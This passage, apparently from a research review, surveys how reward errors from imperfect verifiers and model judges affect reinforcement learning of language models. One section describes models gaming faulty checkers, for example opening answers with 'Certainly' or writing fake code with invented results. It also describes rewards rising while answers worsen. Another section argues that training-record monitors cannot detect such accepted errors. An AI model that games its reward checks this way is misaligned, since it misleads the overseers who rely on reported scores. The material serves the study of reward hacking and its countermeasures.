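The sign of J has the effect the formula predicts. A model still improves when its judge wrongly rejects 70% of correct programs, but training with a judge slightly worse than chance ruins the model. Rad and colleagues argue that random errors only slow training, so more compute would make up for them, but their runs were too short to confirm this. They also left out a common penalty for drifting from the original model, and their own analysis shows that label errors do lower the final result when this penalty is used.

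Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found even greater tolerance with a larger Qwen model. For some programming problems, they reversed the rewards for the whole group of answers. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average score stayed within 1 point of the 89.0% achieved with clean rewards. It fell by 2 points at 30% and dropped substantially at 40%. The number of runs was small, and the true losses could be larger.

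Errors in individual rewards did more damage than reversed groups. At a 10% error rate, they lowered the best score by 3.6 to 4.6 points compared with training on clean rewards. Individual errors scramble the ranking of answers within a group, while a reversed group inverts the ranking but otherwise preserves it, and the ranking will probably be correct the next time the problem comes up.

Persistent errors don't average out like this. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a model on mathematics problems in which some or all of the answer keys were wrong answers written by a model. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points with 10% of the keys wrong and by 9.8 points with all of them wrong. On a problem with a wrong key, the checker rejects every correct answer and accepts a mistake that the model is inclined to make, so J is negative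 on that problem, whatever it is on average. The model also earned far higher rewards from the wrong keys than from the right ones, because the wrong keys matched mistakes it already made.

Earlier work had reported that models learn nearly as well from entirely wrong answer keys as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang found that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers in that work's data were correct, because the problem had several valid answers or the automatic comparison had missed an equivalent one. These correct answers had hidden the harm that wrong labels do. Algorithms designed to correct for label noise, most of which assume that errors are random, didn't help.

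Errors in human labels also made models less accurate. Zhu and Kang reviewed 600 examples from a dataset that pairs questions with database queries and found that 372 needed changes. Five models trained on the original examples were 5% to 12% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones. Training on corrected human labels helped less in the TRUE study, where far fewer labels were wrong.

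### Errors that the model can learn to trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compares random errors with errors that follow a rule. The researchers trained two small models on sums with decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and built specific faults into the checker.

False alarms that followed a rule did surprisingly little harm when the model could get around the rule. When the checker rejected every correct answer in English, hardly any correct answers earned a reward at first. Qwen then switched to Chinese and kept learning, while OLMo repeated words in its answers until the language-detection software no longer recognised them as English. If a checker rejects every answer on some subject, the model can't learn that subject. A factuality judge may do this with obscure people if it finds no evidence about them.

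Systematic errors by the checker had a different effect. In one version, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", and the model learned to open with it. Its arithmetic stayed mostly correct, but it stopped improving because every answer now got the full reward. When the accepted word was "python", the model began writing imitation computer code followed by an invented result. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 0.6% for "python", compared with 64.3% for "Certainly" and 85.6% for a correct checker.

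The two words have different effects because they appear in answers of different quality. Egashira and colleagues compared how good the answers containing a phrase were with how good other answers were, before the training. Rewarding a phrase that usually appears in good answers holds the model back, while rewarding a common phrase that appears in bad answers ruins it. A rare phrase from bad answers tends to disappear before the model can exploit it.

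The initial error rate did not predict any of these results. In another test, a checker that accepted wrong answers slightly above or below the true value kept the models from improving much. A checker that accepted such answers on only one side of the true value made fewer errors at the start, but the models trained with it ended up worse, perhaps because they learned to aim too high or too low.

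Plesner and colleagues saw something similar when they used model judges and planted no faults. They replaced the program tests with a judge that predicted whether a program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 87.1%, close to the clean 90.0%. With a four-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 70.4%, and the score later fell to 65.2% while the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges accepted over 90% of correct results, but the smaller judge's acceptances were right less often. These are single runs, and Plesner and colleagues say they don't prove the model had found a particular trick.

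### Do false alarms or misses hurt more?

The usual view is that misses do more harm than false alarms. At J = 0.3, Rad and colleagues' model solved 16.0% of problems when all the errors were false alarms and 14.6% when they were all misses. They recommend particular caution about misses, which is surely right for errors that a model can exploit.

For random errors, their own equation gives a less general answer. If w is the share of a model's answers that are wrong, the simplest version is

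rate of change of w = −η·(J/σ)·[w(1 − w)]²

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. For the same J, learning is faster when σ is smaller. At the start, about 87% of the model's answers were wrong. With false alarms only, the judge then rejects nearly everything, σ is 0.19 and J/σ is 1.56. With misses only, most of the many wrong answers get a reward at random, σ is 0.44 and J/σ is 0.68. So misses should slow early training more, and they did.

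Once more than half of the answers are right, the order reverses and false alarms do more harm than misses. With 90% right, J/σ is 0.68 for false alarms and 1.76 for misses. Rad and colleagues' long-run formulas also imply that misses do less harm, although they cite the formulas in support of the opposite result. Most claims by a good model are true, so random false alarms may be the more harmful kind of error in factuality training. No one seems to have tested this on factual claims, and relaxing about misses on this basis would be risky, because a model can often exploit a real judge's misses, unlike random ones. The asymmetric tests by Plesner and colleagues can't show which error is worse, because their way of adding errors gives the model exactly the same signals if the two rates are swapped.

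Gupta and Joshi also describe an experiment in which judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a model worse and judges with 92% or more improved it. VeriScore's accuracy of 79% to 84% is close to the lower figure. But accuracy depends on the base rate, and the experiment used a different kind of task, so the comparison is a reason to test such a judge but doesn't settle whether it would make a model worse.

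### Why the training record can't show the problem

Rewards can rise during training even as a model's answers get worse. Suppose a judge never rejects a correct answer. Early in training, it accepts 50% of the model's answers, and a fifth of those are wrong. Later it accepts 60%, and two fifths of those are wrong. The reward has risen by 10 points, but the share of all answers that are correct has fallen from 40% to 36%.

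Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that nothing recorded during training can distinguish real progress from errors that the judge accepts. Their argument compares two worlds in which the judge gives exactly the same verdicts. In the first, everything it accepts is correct, and in the second, some of it is wrong. The model receives the same rewards in both, so it learns the same things and the training records are identical. A monitor that uses these records and raises the alarm in the second world must therefore raise it equally often in the first. For the same reason, no adjustment based on those records alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking correct answers.

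The proof covers only information from the judge itself, and other sources can add to that, such as a person who knows the subject and reads the answers. Moya and colleagues used true labels for some of the answers the judge had accepted to steer training away from accepted errors. In a test with a language model, this reversed a decline in correctness. Egashira and colleagues switched to a perfect checker at intervals. Using it on every tenth step was mostly enough when the faulty checker had only stalled the model, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step, which would be far too expensive with human labels.

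Chen and colleagues trained FactGRPO with a faster version of VeriScore and tested it with the original, which they regard as partial evidence that the model hadn't just adapted to one judge. This evidence is rather weak because the two versions work in the same way and probably accept many of the same false claims. A better test would have people check accepted claims from the model before and after training. The audit by Amatya and colleagues covered all six models but included only about 25 accepted claims from each. If one of 25 were false, the 95% interval for the share of accepted claims that are false would run from 1% to 20%, so that share could have risen several-fold during training without the audit detecting it.
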